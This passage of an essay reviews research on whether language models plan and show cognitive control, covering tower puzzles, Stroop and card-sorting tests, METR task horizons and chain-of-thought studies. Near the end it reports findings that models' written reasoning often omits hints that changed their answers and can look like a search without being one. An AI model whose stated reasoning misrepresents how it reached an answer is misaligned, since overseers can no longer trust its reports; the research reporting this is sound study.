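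Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different formula. They gave R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models the binary rule for ten disks, labelled the disks at random so that a memorized solution would not work, and asked for the first c moves. Accuracy collapsed in the same way as before, although the models no longer had to find a method. Raju and Netrapalli think that attention gives slightly too much weight to irrelevant tokens, and that these errors add up until the model picks a wrong token. Their formula has two fitted numbers, a noise level r and the number of directions in which errors can occur. With two directions, it reduces to

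accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (rc²)).

If r is 0.00001, the model is nearly always right over 100 moves, right 63 per cent of the time over 316 moves and right 10 per cent of the time over 1,000. Accuracy stays high for longer than it would if errors were independent, then drops faster. The formula fitted most of the tasks tested well, but many mechanisms could produce a curve of this shape, so the fit only modestly supports the explanation. The formula does show that failures of execution alone can look like a collapse of reasoning.

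### One move at a time

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, isolated execution more directly by putting an optimal strategy in the prompt and asking for each move in a separate call that showed only the current position. With up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate on any single move was at most 8 per cent. Most of its errors came from choosing the wrong move rather than recording the result incorrectly.

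An error rate of 8 per cent would make a long solution fail, but voting on each move can correct the errors. If errors are independent, the majority of 11 answers is wrong only about once in 12,000 moves, which gives a 92 per cent chance of completing all 1,023 moves correctly. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* used voting to solve the puzzle with 20 disks.

Voting fails when a model keeps making the same error. In Checker Jumping, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few positions, often because they dropped or added a checker while copying a long row of identical letters. Pushkin and Abbé had the models write out the next eight moves and combined the overlapping answers. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini's success rate rose from 0 to 76 per cent. Looking ahead can therefore help catch errors in execution as well as choose a plan.

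### Results for newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. All six solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but at the fourth level performance collapsed for all except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5 Pro was among the models that collapsed, although it did best on logic problems with many constraints.

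Utsho and colleagues argue that genuine algorithmic reasoning should decline gradually, and that an abrupt collapse suggests shallow rules of thumb. The table above shows why this doesn't follow for the Tower of Hanoi. They also count an answer as a collapse when it is incomplete or unreadable, so GPT-5 Pro may have stopped writing rather than made a wrong move. The related GPT-5 did about as well as conventional planners in tests by Corrêa and colleagues, so a general inability to plan probably doesn't explain the collapse.

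The Tower of London avoids the problem of length. In April 2025, Žužek tested five models on seven problems that needed two to seven moves. Each model made 21 attempts in total, and an attempt counted as a success only if it reached the target in the fewest possible moves.

| Model | Solved, out of 21 | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 17 | 81 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14 | 67 |
| Qwen 235B-A22B | 13 | 62 |
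| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 43 |
| Mistral 12B | 7 | 33 |

No model solved the seven-move problem. Žužek takes this as evidence that the models lack abstract, multi-step reasoning, which is a lot to infer from a single problem, especially since one unnecessary move counted as failure. The study also reports that the average of 57 per cent was significantly above 50 per cent, with a t-value of 11.92, but the published average and standard deviation give a t-value of about 1.5, which is not significant.

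These scores are old. In 2026 tests by Hao and colleagues, GPT-5 solved most Tower of London puzzles without a scaffold, including some that needed more than seven moves. A brief search found no tower results for models released since then.

### Failures in patients and in models

A clinician compares a patient's score with those of healthy people and of patients with damage elsewhere. The patient can see the pegs, so they don't have to remember where the balls are. The problems take only a few moves, so small slips are unlikely to add up to failure. A patient who fails more likely has trouble looking ahead or resisting an obvious move.

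These two problems are hard to separate even in patients. In 1995 Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman gave the Tower of Hanoi to 20 people with frontal damage, who did worse than healthy people. Goel and Grafman attributed the difference to trouble with moves that seem to lead away from the goal, such as taking a disk off the peg where it has to end up, rather than to a general inability to plan.

A model that fails with ten disks may have learned the method but lose track of a disk, stop writing too early or run out of space. Most healthy people would probably also make a mistake if they had to recite all 1,023 moves without pegs or paper, and nobody would take that as evidence of frontal damage. Success is also ambiguous evidence of planning, because a model may have learned the standard solution from its training data.

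Short problems with unfamiliar targets are closer to the clinical test. If a model were shown the balls' positions after every move and still kept putting the blue ball on peg 1 too early, its difficulty would resemble a patient's. Researchers could test this by giving models many such problems, half with a tempting wrong move and half without, and comparing the scores.

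## Tests of cognitive control

A tempting wrong move in the Tower of London tests both foresight and self-control. Other psychological tests demand control but hardly any foresight. Researchers have given these tests to language models, and the results bear on the premise that the models have no controller.

In people, control has at least three components, which are correlated but separable. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, use this standard division, and the usual tests fit it as follows:

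| Component | Test | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibiting a habitual response | Stroop | Name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour |
| Inhibiting a habitual response | Flanker | Report the middle symbol in a row and ignore its neighbours |
| Switching rules | Wisconsin card sorting | Work out a sorting rule from feedback and adapt when it changes without warning |
| Holding and updating information | n-back | Say whether each letter matches the one n places earlier |

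Healthy people rarely get a Stroop or flanker item wrong. Conflict mainly slows them down. Language models have no comparable reaction time, so researchers count errors instead, and conflict has only a small effect on errors in humans.

### A Stroop item in text

A text version needs something to replace the ink. An item might look like this:

> Word: RED
> Ink colour: blue
> Name the ink colour and ignore the word.

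The two lines still give different colours, and the instruction still determines which one is correct. On a matching item, both lines give red, so there is no conflict. But the text version lacks what makes the original hard. People read words out of lifelong habit and seldom name ink colours, whereas a model has to read both lines. If it wrongly answers "red", it has used the wrong line, but not clearly out of habit. Some researchers therefore show coloured words to vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text.

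### CogBattery

The broadest comparison uses text. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 psychological tests to 54 open models from 23 families, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. The models ranged from 0.36 billion to 141 billion weights. Three of them, a small Qwen3 and two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, could reason before answering, and the other 51 had to answer directly. The study included no closed models, so it offers little evidence about the strongest systems.

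The models answered 92.6 per cent of matching Stroop items correctly and 55.5 per cent of conflicting ones. People's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 92.5 per cent in published records of the original test. The models gave the written word on 37.6 per cent of conflicting items, compared with 4.2 per cent for people. Every model family gave the written word more often than people did.

Nine models had at least 27 billion weights, and none of these could reason first. Their results differ a good deal from the average:

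| Measure, in per cent | People | All 54 models | Nine largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors under conflict | 5.1 | 37.1 | 9.4 |
| Flanker: extra errors under conflict | 5.9 | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| Go/no-go: responses that should have been withheld | 21.4 | 25.4 | 0 |
| 2-back: "match" for ordinary letters that don't match | 7.1 | 32.8 | 42.2 |

On the Stroop test, the excess of written-word answers shrank from 33 percentage points to 9 in the large models, and only four of the nine large models gave the word more often than people did. If the transformer design ruled out this kind of control, the problem should not shrink so much in larger models. Nine models are too few to show that the problem disappears.

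The flanker average covers all 54 models, but only 18 of them clearly beat chance when all the symbols pointed the same way. A model that guesses throughout shows no effect of conflict. Among the 18, conflict raised the error rate by about 32 percentage points more than it did in people.

In the go/no-go task, people press a button for one colour and hold back for any other. The large models got a perfect score, never responding when they shouldn't have. This is weak evidence of self-control, because much of the difficulty of holding back comes from time pressure, which the text version lacks.

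The n-back result is the most puzzling. In the 2-back version, the sequence G, V, g calls for "match", because the third letter repeats the first. The models don't need to remember earlier letters, which stay visible, yet they often accepted letters that didn't match. Larger models did no better. Of the 32 models that told matches from other letters better than chance, only three had a balanced accuracy of 80 per cent or more, and they were the three that could reason before answering. Counting back two places and comparing letters seems hard to do in a single step and much easier in writing, though three small models are too few to establish this. Hou and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models failed at n-back because they misunderstood the task.

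### Memory and card sorting

De Langis and colleagues tested open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on memory as well as control. The six main models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people manage about seven. The models' accuracy at repeating 15 digits backwards ranged from 0 to 83 per cent, while people can typically repeat five digits backwards. The researchers conclude that the models have more working memory than people but weaker control. However, repeating digits is a weak test of a model's memory, because the digits remain in the prompt and the model only has to copy them, as a person could from a written list.

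Reasoning improved accuracy in their flanker test. Llama-3.1-8B identified the middle letter 94.4 per cent of the time when its neighbours called for the same answer, but 47.1 per cent of the time when they called for the other one, which is about as good as guessing between two answers. A version of the same model trained to reason scored 97.7 and 91.0 per cent. In a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, reasoning raised accuracy on conflicting items from 63.8 to 98.5 per cent. The models wrote hundreds of tokens or more to solve a problem that takes people half a second.

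The models did much worse at card sorting. Each model sorted 102 cards by number, colour or shape and was told after each card whether it was right. The rule changed every 10 to 15 turns. With instructions like those given to people, the models scored between 12 and 41 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for healthy adults. Picking one of the three rules at random each time would give about 33 per cent. Spelling out a strategy (keep the rule after "correct", change it after "incorrect") raised the best score to 50 per cent, and adding headings raised it to 52.

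People with frontal damage tend to keep using an old rule after it has changed. The models made this error on at most 10 per cent of cards, slightly less than the 12 per cent for healthy adults, because the models seldom settled on a rule in the first place. They made other errors on 39 to 81 per cent of cards, compared with 9 per cent for healthy adults. This pattern differs from that of frontal damage, although a clinician who saw only the total number of errors might suspect such damage.

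Reasoning brought little improvement. The version of Llama trained to reason did no better than the ordinary one, and Qwen3-8B reached 53 per cent at best. Their chains of thought often ran past 30,000 tokens, included made-up cards or led the model to abandon a correct rule. In one case Qwen wrote that its last answer had been right, then added, "But maybe the rule changed?" These models had only 8 billion weights. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reports that larger models such as GPT-4o matched people at card sorting when given the cards as text and prompted to reason step by step.

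Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, turned the idea into a test of agents at work. An agent handles 90 scheduling requests using three groups of tools that appear to do the same job. Only one group works at any time, and it can change without warning after turns 15, 40 and 65. Ye multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ.

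GPT-5.5 finished between 69 and 100 per cent of the tasks, depending on the sequence of changes, even though its average of 0.14 on this measure suggests a severe failure to adapt. It kept calling the working tools but also called others, which lowered its score. An agent that calls all three groups every time has a share of one third in each period, so it scores 0.11 after two changes even though it could complete every task. Calling extra tools is a sensible precaution when the extra calls have little downside.

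Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that last succeeded and to switch after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 0.38 to 0.74, so much of the stronger models' apparent rigidity disappeared once Ye told them what counted as good performance. The two weaker models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and MiMo-V2.5, hardly improved and often left out the working tools altogether.

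### The executive-control critique of attention

Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan make the strongest claims about control in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, published in June 2026. They showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet pictures of up to 40 coloured words and asked for the ink colours. GPT-4o was right 91 per cent of the time with five mismatched words, 57 per cent with ten and 15 per cent with 40, according to PNAS Nexus' news release, *AI fails classic attention test*. Claude's accuracy fell more slowly, to 76 per cent with 20 words and 24 per cent with 40. People stay around 95 per cent accurate even in very long tests, according to TechRadar's report on the paper, *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*.

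The control conditions show that list length alone does not explain the errors. Both models read the words almost perfectly, and they named the colours well when the words matched or were replaced by rows of coloured Xs. As the mismatched lists grew, the models began reading the words instead of naming their colours. In one informal trial, Claude recognized a picture as a Stroop test without being told, yet it named only seven of the ten colours correctly.

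Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers lack an explicit mechanism for executive control and fail to increase control as interference rises. In their abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, they call transformer attention "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflict over long contexts. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that attention has no separate gate that could hold information back, because the weights that rank information are part of the same operation that retrieves it.

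In an interview with the journalist Eric Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, Patel describes attention as a soft constraint on reading, where executive control would impose a hard one. The softmax function does work this way, since it never gives an item a weight of exactly zero. Suppose that the right colour scores Δ points higher than each of n distracting words. Together, the words then receive this share of the attention:

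n / (n + e^Δ).

If Δ is 2, five words receive 40 per cent of the attention and 40 words receive 84 per cent. If Δ is 10, even 40 words receive only 0.2 per cent. A soft constraint could therefore fail as a list grows, but it can become nearly hard if training widens the gap. This calculation is only an illustration, because real models have many heads and layers, and outsiders can't inspect these scores in GPT-4o or Claude. Gong and Zhang, in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, had earlier suspected that attention explains why n-back scores fall as n increases.

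Patel concedes much of this in the interview. He says the team does not claim that the task is impossible for language models, and that more training data could probably let them handle longer lists. He objects that they would then have learned control for one task instead of a general ability. That claim is much weaker than saying the models have a fundamental limit, and a Stroop test alone can't establish it.

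The main experiments also used models from 2024. In September 2025 the team ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found only slight improvements. GPT-5 in its thinking mode sometimes wrote a program to read the colours and then made no mistakes. Patel regards both programs and chains of thought as ways of avoiding the test, much as a person might blur their vision to avoid reading the words. This is fair for a program that measures the colour of pixels, because it never faces the conflict between word and ink. It is less fair for a model that writes "the word says red, but the ink is blue" and then answers "blue", because identifying the habitual answer and rejecting it to follow the instruction is what cognitive control means.

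### Control without a control module

Results for single words suggest that a separate control module may be unnecessary. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, tested 47 vision-language models on Stroop and flanker tasks and on variants such as a photograph of a tennis racket labelled "skateboard". A single conflict lowered average accuracy from 85.2 to 56.7 per cent. On the classic versions, however, the larger models did about as well with conflict as without it, even though they had no built-in control system. Older neural-network models of the Stroop task had special units to strengthen colour naming.

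Wang and colleagues also used harder items that combine two conflicts. Small models guessed, while larger ones scored above chance when the cues agreed and below chance when they conflicted. The researchers compare this to people answering within a fraction of a second, and count it as a sign of humanlike control. But a score below chance shows that the misleading cue interfered with the answer, not that the model had the control to overcome it.

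*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) provides more direct evidence that models can increase control. People do better on a conflicting item when the previous item was also conflicting. Twelve of 13 vision-language models showed the same pattern, and the exception was probably already too accurate to improve. In one small model, InternVL 3.5 4B, Hu found a group of features in layers 24 and 25 that responded to conflict. Switching them off caused many more errors on conflicting items but had little effect on matching ones. Training had apparently produced something that works like a controller inside the ordinary layers.

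The behavioural result has a simpler possible explanation. If the word RED appears in red ink, the answer "red" doesn't reveal whether the question is about the word or the ink. After a conflicting item, the model's earlier answer may serve as an example of what to do. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes the question "What color is the word in this image?" as ambiguous and reports that a more specific prompt changed the amount of interference but did not remove it. Hu's experiment with the internal features is harder to explain this way.

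These findings are compatible with Patel and colleagues' results. A large model may handle one conflict well and still fail when a single picture contains 40, where an early mistake also becomes part of the text that guides its next answer. That would be a limit on how long the model can maintain control over many conflicts, rather than a complete lack of control.

### Human tests and machine abilities

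Testing chatbots as if they were patients reached a wide audience in December 2024, when the BMJ published a study by the neurologists Roy Dayan and Benjamin Uliel and the data scientist Gal Koplewitz. They gave chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a 30-point dementia screening test on which 26 or above is usually considered normal. GPT-4o scored 26, GPT-4 and Claude scored 25, and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. The chatbots did badly at drawing a clock and at joining numbers and letters in order, and only GPT-4o passed the conflicting part of a Stroop test. The researchers noted that older versions scored lower, as older patients tend to.

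The study appeared in the journal's light-hearted Christmas issue, and its models are long out of date. The comparison with ageing also fails, because dementia is a decline from an earlier level and an old chatbot hasn't declined since its release. The threshold comes from the scores of people who can see and hold a pencil. A person who can't draw a clock may be losing the ability to plan and to judge space, whereas a chatbot may fail because it has had little practice at drawing with text characters.

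The same doubt applies to the more careful studies. A person's score on a test is informative partly because it predicts their scores on related tests. Hou and colleagues checked whether this holds for models. Scores on the digit-span and n-back tests had a correlation of 0.32 in people, as one would expect if both draw on working memory, but 0.08 in the models. Digit-span and Stroop scores were almost unrelated in people (0.06) but clearly related in the models (0.44).

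They then tried to predict how an unfamiliar family of models would do on one test. Using the family's scores on other tests said to measure the same ability reduced the error by 3 per cent, which was too small to distinguish from no improvement. About 15 per cent of all possible random groupings of the tests did at least as well. The labels "working memory" and "cognitive control" therefore describe where the tests come from, but may not describe abilities that the models have or lack.

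This undermines both the inference from a low Stroop score to a missing prefrontal cortex and the inference from a high go/no-go score to good self-control. No people took the text versions, so some of the difference between people and models may come from the change of format. The differences in individual tests are still real. However the failure is interpreted, a model that answers with the wrong colour has failed to follow a simple instruction.

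### Goals over long work

Anyone who takes the Stroop results as a general verdict has to explain how language models finish long projects. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and then measures how often a model completes each one. It fits the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success declines, and σ again turns a number into a probability. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR put it at about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. In February 2026 its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, though with a range of 6 to 98 hours, because the model had nearly outgrown the available tasks. The strongest models have improved since.

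The horizon measures how long a person would need for a task, and the model may finish much sooner. It reflects programming skill as well as persistence. But even a skilled model could hardly complete such tasks if it lost track of its goal after a few dozen steps. So the growth of the horizon is good evidence that models have become better at keeping to a goal, at least in software work with a clear test of success.

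Long tasks are easier than a Stroop list in some respects. The instructions remain in the text, and an agent can write a list of remaining steps and consult it later. It can see from a failing test what is still wrong. It can also go back and correct a mistake, which a participant naming colours one after another can't do. In most programming, the habitual next step is the right one, so the goal and the habit seldom conflict. But an agent might work well for hours and still slip if a user asks for a naming convention that differs from the one in nearly all its training code.

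In people too, one of the two abilities can be impaired without the other. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal damage. The patients did well on intelligence tests, and some also did well on standard tests of frontal lobe function, but all three had great difficulty with a set of simple errands in a shopping street, which they had to organize themselves without prompting. They knew what they had to do, but they broke rules and left errands unfinished.

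Miller and Cohen's theory of the prefrontal cortex is mainly about how an active goal overcomes a habit, so the Stroop task is central to it. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes patients with prefrontal damage who, when told to go somewhere new, often ended up at a familiar destination instead. For goals that last all day, Miller and Cohen propose that the hippocampus supplies reminders. A coding agent does something similar when it rereads its task list. Its success over many hours counts against the claim that language models can't keep to a goal, but it tests the prefrontal theory only at steps where the goal requires departing from habit.

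## Whether written reasoning counts as planning

A coding agent that rereads its task list relies on text to keep to its goal. Reasoning models also rely on text to plan, writing out the consequences of actions before they answer. One can cite their success both for and against the neuroscientists' argument.

### Refutation or confirmation

The case for a refutation runs as follows:

1. The argument of 2023 concluded that language models cannot plan reliably.
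2. A reasoning model is a language model. Like GPT-4, it is a transformer that produces one token at a time.
3. Reasoning models solve new planning problems without an outside program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks.
4. Therefore, some language models can plan.

The case for a confirmation uses the same results:

1. The argument of 2023 was that language models needed something more before they could plan.
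2. Without written reasoning, the networks still plan badly. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 6 per cent of Hao and colleagues' Tower of London puzzles without reasoning and 79 per cent with it.
3. Written steps supply what was missing, namely a place to keep intermediate results and a chance to reject bad ones.
4. Therefore, the critics were right that the bare network needed an addition.

The disagreement is partly about what "language model" means. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati called their first evaluation of o1 *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, separating "large reasoning models" from LLMs. If a language model is a network trained only to predict text, o1 is not a counterexample to the claim that language models cannot plan, but it is still one to the broader claim that transformers cannot plan, because reinforcement learning changes a network's weights and not its architecture.

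DeepSeek made R1 from the same base network as V3, with the same layers and no new module. It added further training and more computing time for each answer. GPT-4 could already write intermediate steps in 2023, and CogEval included prompts that asked for them, but GPT-4 lacked the skill to use them well. This supports the view that something had to change, but not the view that models need separate parts modelled on the brain.

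The "bare network" is also hard to define. A single pass through the layers yields one token, and GPT-4's failed routes were many tokens long. The models that failed and those that succeeded all ran in a loop, with their own output as input. Anyone who says that the loop disqualifies o1 has to explain why it did not also disqualify GPT-4 from being tested.

A narrower version of the confirmation is much harder to dispute. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer of fixed depth can compute only a limited class of functions in one pass, and that writing out intermediate steps enlarges the class. If standard conjectures about the one-pass class hold, no such transformer could solve every maze before writing its first token, though people can't solve every maze at a glance either.

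### Rollouts in a maze

Written reasoning is therefore more fairly compared with what brains do during a pause for thought than with what they do at a glance. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes a small network that could choose between moving and thinking. The network was recurrent, meaning it fed its internal state back into itself at every step. It had to find a hidden reward in a 4-by-4 maze, then return to it from random squares as often as possible within 20 seconds.

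Each move took 400 milliseconds, and each rollout, a simulated run of up to eight moves, took 120. The network chose imagined moves the same way it chose real ones, and a component trained to predict the next square determined where they led. The network then received the imagined moves as input, along with a signal for whether they had reached the goal.

The researchers built in the ability to run rollouts, but the network learned when to use it through reinforcement learning over 8 million episodes, after which its weights stayed fixed. It ran more rollouts at the start of a trial and far from the goal, which is also when the 94 human participants paused longest. Across individual decisions, the correlation between the network's tendency to run a rollout and human thinking time was only 0.19. It fell to 0.07 once the researchers controlled for distance from the goal, so much of the match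 arises because longer routes take longer to plan.

The content of the rollouts mattered. The network became more likely to actually take a rollout's first move if that rollout reached the goal, and less likely if it missed. When the researchers withheld the results from the network, extra rollouts helped much less.

Something similar may happen in rats. When a rat stops, its place cells often fire in rapid sequences, called replays, that trace routes through the maze. In recordings that Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar reanalysed, replays avoided walls and passed through the goal more often than they would by chance. The rat was also more likely to set off in a replay's direction if that replay had reached the goal. In *What's going on in our brains when we plan?*, an announcement by Cambridge's Department of Engineering, Mattar describes the prefrontal cortex as a simulator that tests actions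 on a cognitive map stored in the hippocampus.

The recordings can't show that replay caused the rats' choices, because a rat already about to go home might replay the way there. Some researchers doubt that replay serves planning at all. The network's makers also acknowledge that it resembles replay partly by design.

Chain of thought closely resembles these rollouts. In both cases, a network with fixed weights generates a possible course of action step by step and receives the result as input before committing to it. Both networks learned to do this usefully because success was rewarded.

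The parallel between the maze network and a reasoning model is imperfect. The maze network had a separate predictor, which its makers compare to the hippocampus, whereas a reasoning model uses the same layers to propose a step and to work out its result. Their training also differs. Reinforcement learning directly makes a reasoning model's useful written steps more probable. The maze network's training treated rollouts as part of the environment, so their content improved only as the network's real moves improved.

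### Settling on a whole path

In a newer theory of the prefrontal cortex, Jensen, Behrens and colleagues (2026) propose that different groups of neurons represent different future times and settle on a path together, without rollouts. They call this mechanism a spacetime attractor in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, published in eLife in October.

In the six-room problem, there would be neurons for "room 2 after one step", "room 4 after two steps" and so on. Neurons for compatible events, such as these two, excite each other, while neurons for incompatible events, such as being in room 1 and room 2 at the same time, inhibit each other. One input keeps the lobby active as the starting point, and another favours the room with 50 dollars. Activity then spreads in both directions until the neurons for the lobby, room 2, room 4 and room 6 are all active and the neurons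 they inhibit are silent.

The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *A new theory of planning* (2025) compares this to how the visual system fills in the hidden part of an object. The theory builds on recordings from mice in which different neurons represented different steps of future behaviour. Recurrent networks trained on planning tasks arrived at the same solution without being given it. But Jensen says in the centre's announcement that "now we need to test it in a real brain".

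Chain of thought works through future steps one after another, and an early mistake can throw off everything after it, whereas an attractor can revise early and late steps together. Kristopher Jensen is first author on both of the leading proposals for how brains plan. One of them looks a good deal like written reasoning, and brains may well use both mechanisms, so it would be premature to say that written reasoning can't be planning because brains plan in some other way.

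### Thinking time and tokens

De Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that the length of a model's chain of thought predicts how long people spend on the same problem. Of the seven kinds of problem in the published version, arithmetic took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens, while puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most of both.

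Evelina Fedorenko, who led the research, also co-wrote Mahowald and colleagues' paper on language and thought. In MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, she says that until recently she thought neural networks that could reason were a long way off.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's token counts and response times averaged 0.57 within each kind of problem and reached 0.97 across kinds. The second figure is striking but rests on only seven data points. Most of the problems, such as sums and syllogisms, also don't involve choosing actions.

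Hu and Wang summarize three published objections. Vankov and colleagues pointed out that a reasoning model can write at length about 2 + 2, and that changing its effort setting hardly affected its accuracy on five of six tasks. They suspected that the model had learned to be wordy. Hu questioned whether the written reasoning reflects the model's computation. Dujmović argued that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism, and compared a bird with a car.

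Hu and Wang responded to the first objection by running two open models from OpenAI at low, medium and high effort. The correlation with human response times across tasks barely changed, at 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892. They infer that training fixes how a model distributes its effort. But the effort setting made little difference to the length of the reasoning, and almost none in arithmetic. Hu and Wang acknowledge that an unchanged correlation is uninformative in that case.

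Hu and Wang's results for particular sums are better evidence. Carrying slowed people down on sums written in digits but had no reliable effect on sums written in words. The larger model's token counts followed the same pattern, which wordiness alone would not produce. Hu and Wang also cite earlier work in which models trained to imitate a reasoning model's output wrote in the same style but matched people much less well (an average correlation of 0.34 instead of 0.64). This suggests that reinforcement learning contributes something that imitation doesn't.

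Written reasoning may also resemble human deliberation in cases where deliberation hurts performance. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) report that chain of thought can lower models' scores on tasks where deliberation makes people do worse.

All this suggests that written reasoning tracks how much work a problem requires, but it is weaker evidence about the kind of work involved. A conventional planning program also takes longer on harder problems, and people don't usually conclude from this that it thinks like a person.

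### Learning to write out a map

The content of the text can matter as much as its length. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, trained a language model on 50,000 text descriptions of mazes of up to 10 by 10 squares, then tested it on mazes of up to 20 by 20. Each maze had one valid path. Some versions of the model learned to give the path at once, while others learned to write out the squares along it first, as an ordinary chain of thought might.

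Another group of models learned to write what the researchers call a cognitive map. They listed the possible moves from a square and where each one led, did the same for the squares they had reached, and continued until they had connected the goal with the start. They then retraced the path through the resulting tree of moves. In effect, they wrote out a search, including the branches that didn't lead to the goal.

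| What the model wrote first | Mazes solved with the best path (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.0 |
| The path, traced backward from the goal | 26.5 |
| A map, built forward from the start | 61.8 |
| A map, built backward from the goal | 76.5 |

Some of the test mazes were no larger than those in training. If the sizes were evenly spread, these would make up roughly a quarter of the total, so the two lowest scores are about what a model would get by solving only these mazes. The models that wrote maps declined more gradually. They still solved over 40 per cent of mazes with a complexity score of 25, although the highest complexity score in training was 15.

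Prompting did not achieve this. Llama 3, GPT-4o and o1 all failed to produce useful maps when shown up to four examples. But when the examples contained only problems and solutions, o1 solved up to 38 per cent of the mazes. It may have had its own way of searching, which the unfamiliar map format disrupted.

The experiment supports both readings to some extent. A network that answered at once could not handle larger mazes, as the confirmation predicts, but the same network could after training on different text, without a module for maps or control. However, people designed the search that the model learned to write, so the model may only have been executing their algorithm. Momennejad and colleagues had the same worry about detailed prompts. It applies less to o1 and R1, which learned from whether their answers were right.

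### Looking ahead without writing

There is also evidence that transformers look ahead before writing anything. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model without a reasoning mode, as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before Claude began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the line ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green".

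Claude had therefore represented a goal several words ahead and chosen the words in between to reach it. This meets part of the definition of planning, although comparing two rhymes is a very small search. The researchers also said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a transformer with a separate search program. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the transformer alone, on positions where it rated a single line of play as best. A probe of its internal activity could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Altering the activity for the square involved in a later move also made the network worse at choosing its current move.

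Leela's transformer learned only chess, so this doesn't show how far a language model can look ahead unaided. But Leela and the rhymes together show that a transformer can look ahead to some extent in one pass, so the second premise of the confirmation is too sweeping if it denies this. The limit seems to depend on how far ahead the model must look and how hard the problem is. Written steps don't remove every limit, since Lepori and colleagues found that reasoning models made poor use of a grid they had to infer from a walk.

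### Whether the written steps do the work

If a network can look ahead silently, it might also reach its answer silently and write reasoning that played no part in producing it. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how they reach their answers. The researchers slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and R1's 39 per cent. Andrea de Varda says in the MIT News article that written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so he thinks the real computation probably takes place in an abstract, non-linguistic form.

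For written reasoning to count as planning, its steps have to help produce the plan, but they don't have to report everything that influenced it. A model that leaves out a hint it used may still have relied on the steps it wrote down, just as a person who hides their reason for preferring a route may still have planned it.

Stechly, Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues raised a more serious challenge in 2025. They trained small transformers to write out the steps of a standard search algorithm before solving a maze. Models trained on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones and still found the right path. Models trained instead on steps from different mazes did about as well, and in some cases better. The steps these models wrote can't be a search of the maze they were solving, though a reader might mistake them for one.

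This also casts some doubt on the gridworld result. Kim and colleagues did not test a map of the wrong maze, so part of the benefit may have come from the extra tokens, whatever they contained.

However, a model can't always reach its answer without using the text it writes. The last layer's output at one token can reach the first layer at the next only through the token the model writes. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out therefore has to pass through the text, even if the words don't mean what they seem to mean. A model may not need its written steps on short problems, but it almost certainly needs them on problems that require a long search.

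Researchers can test whether a model used a written step in individual cases by editing the text. Suppose a model working on the six rooms has written that room 5 holds 10 dollars, and someone changes this to 100. If the model used the step, it should now choose room 1 or correct the figure to match the prompt. If it chooses room 2 without comment, it probably didn't use the step.

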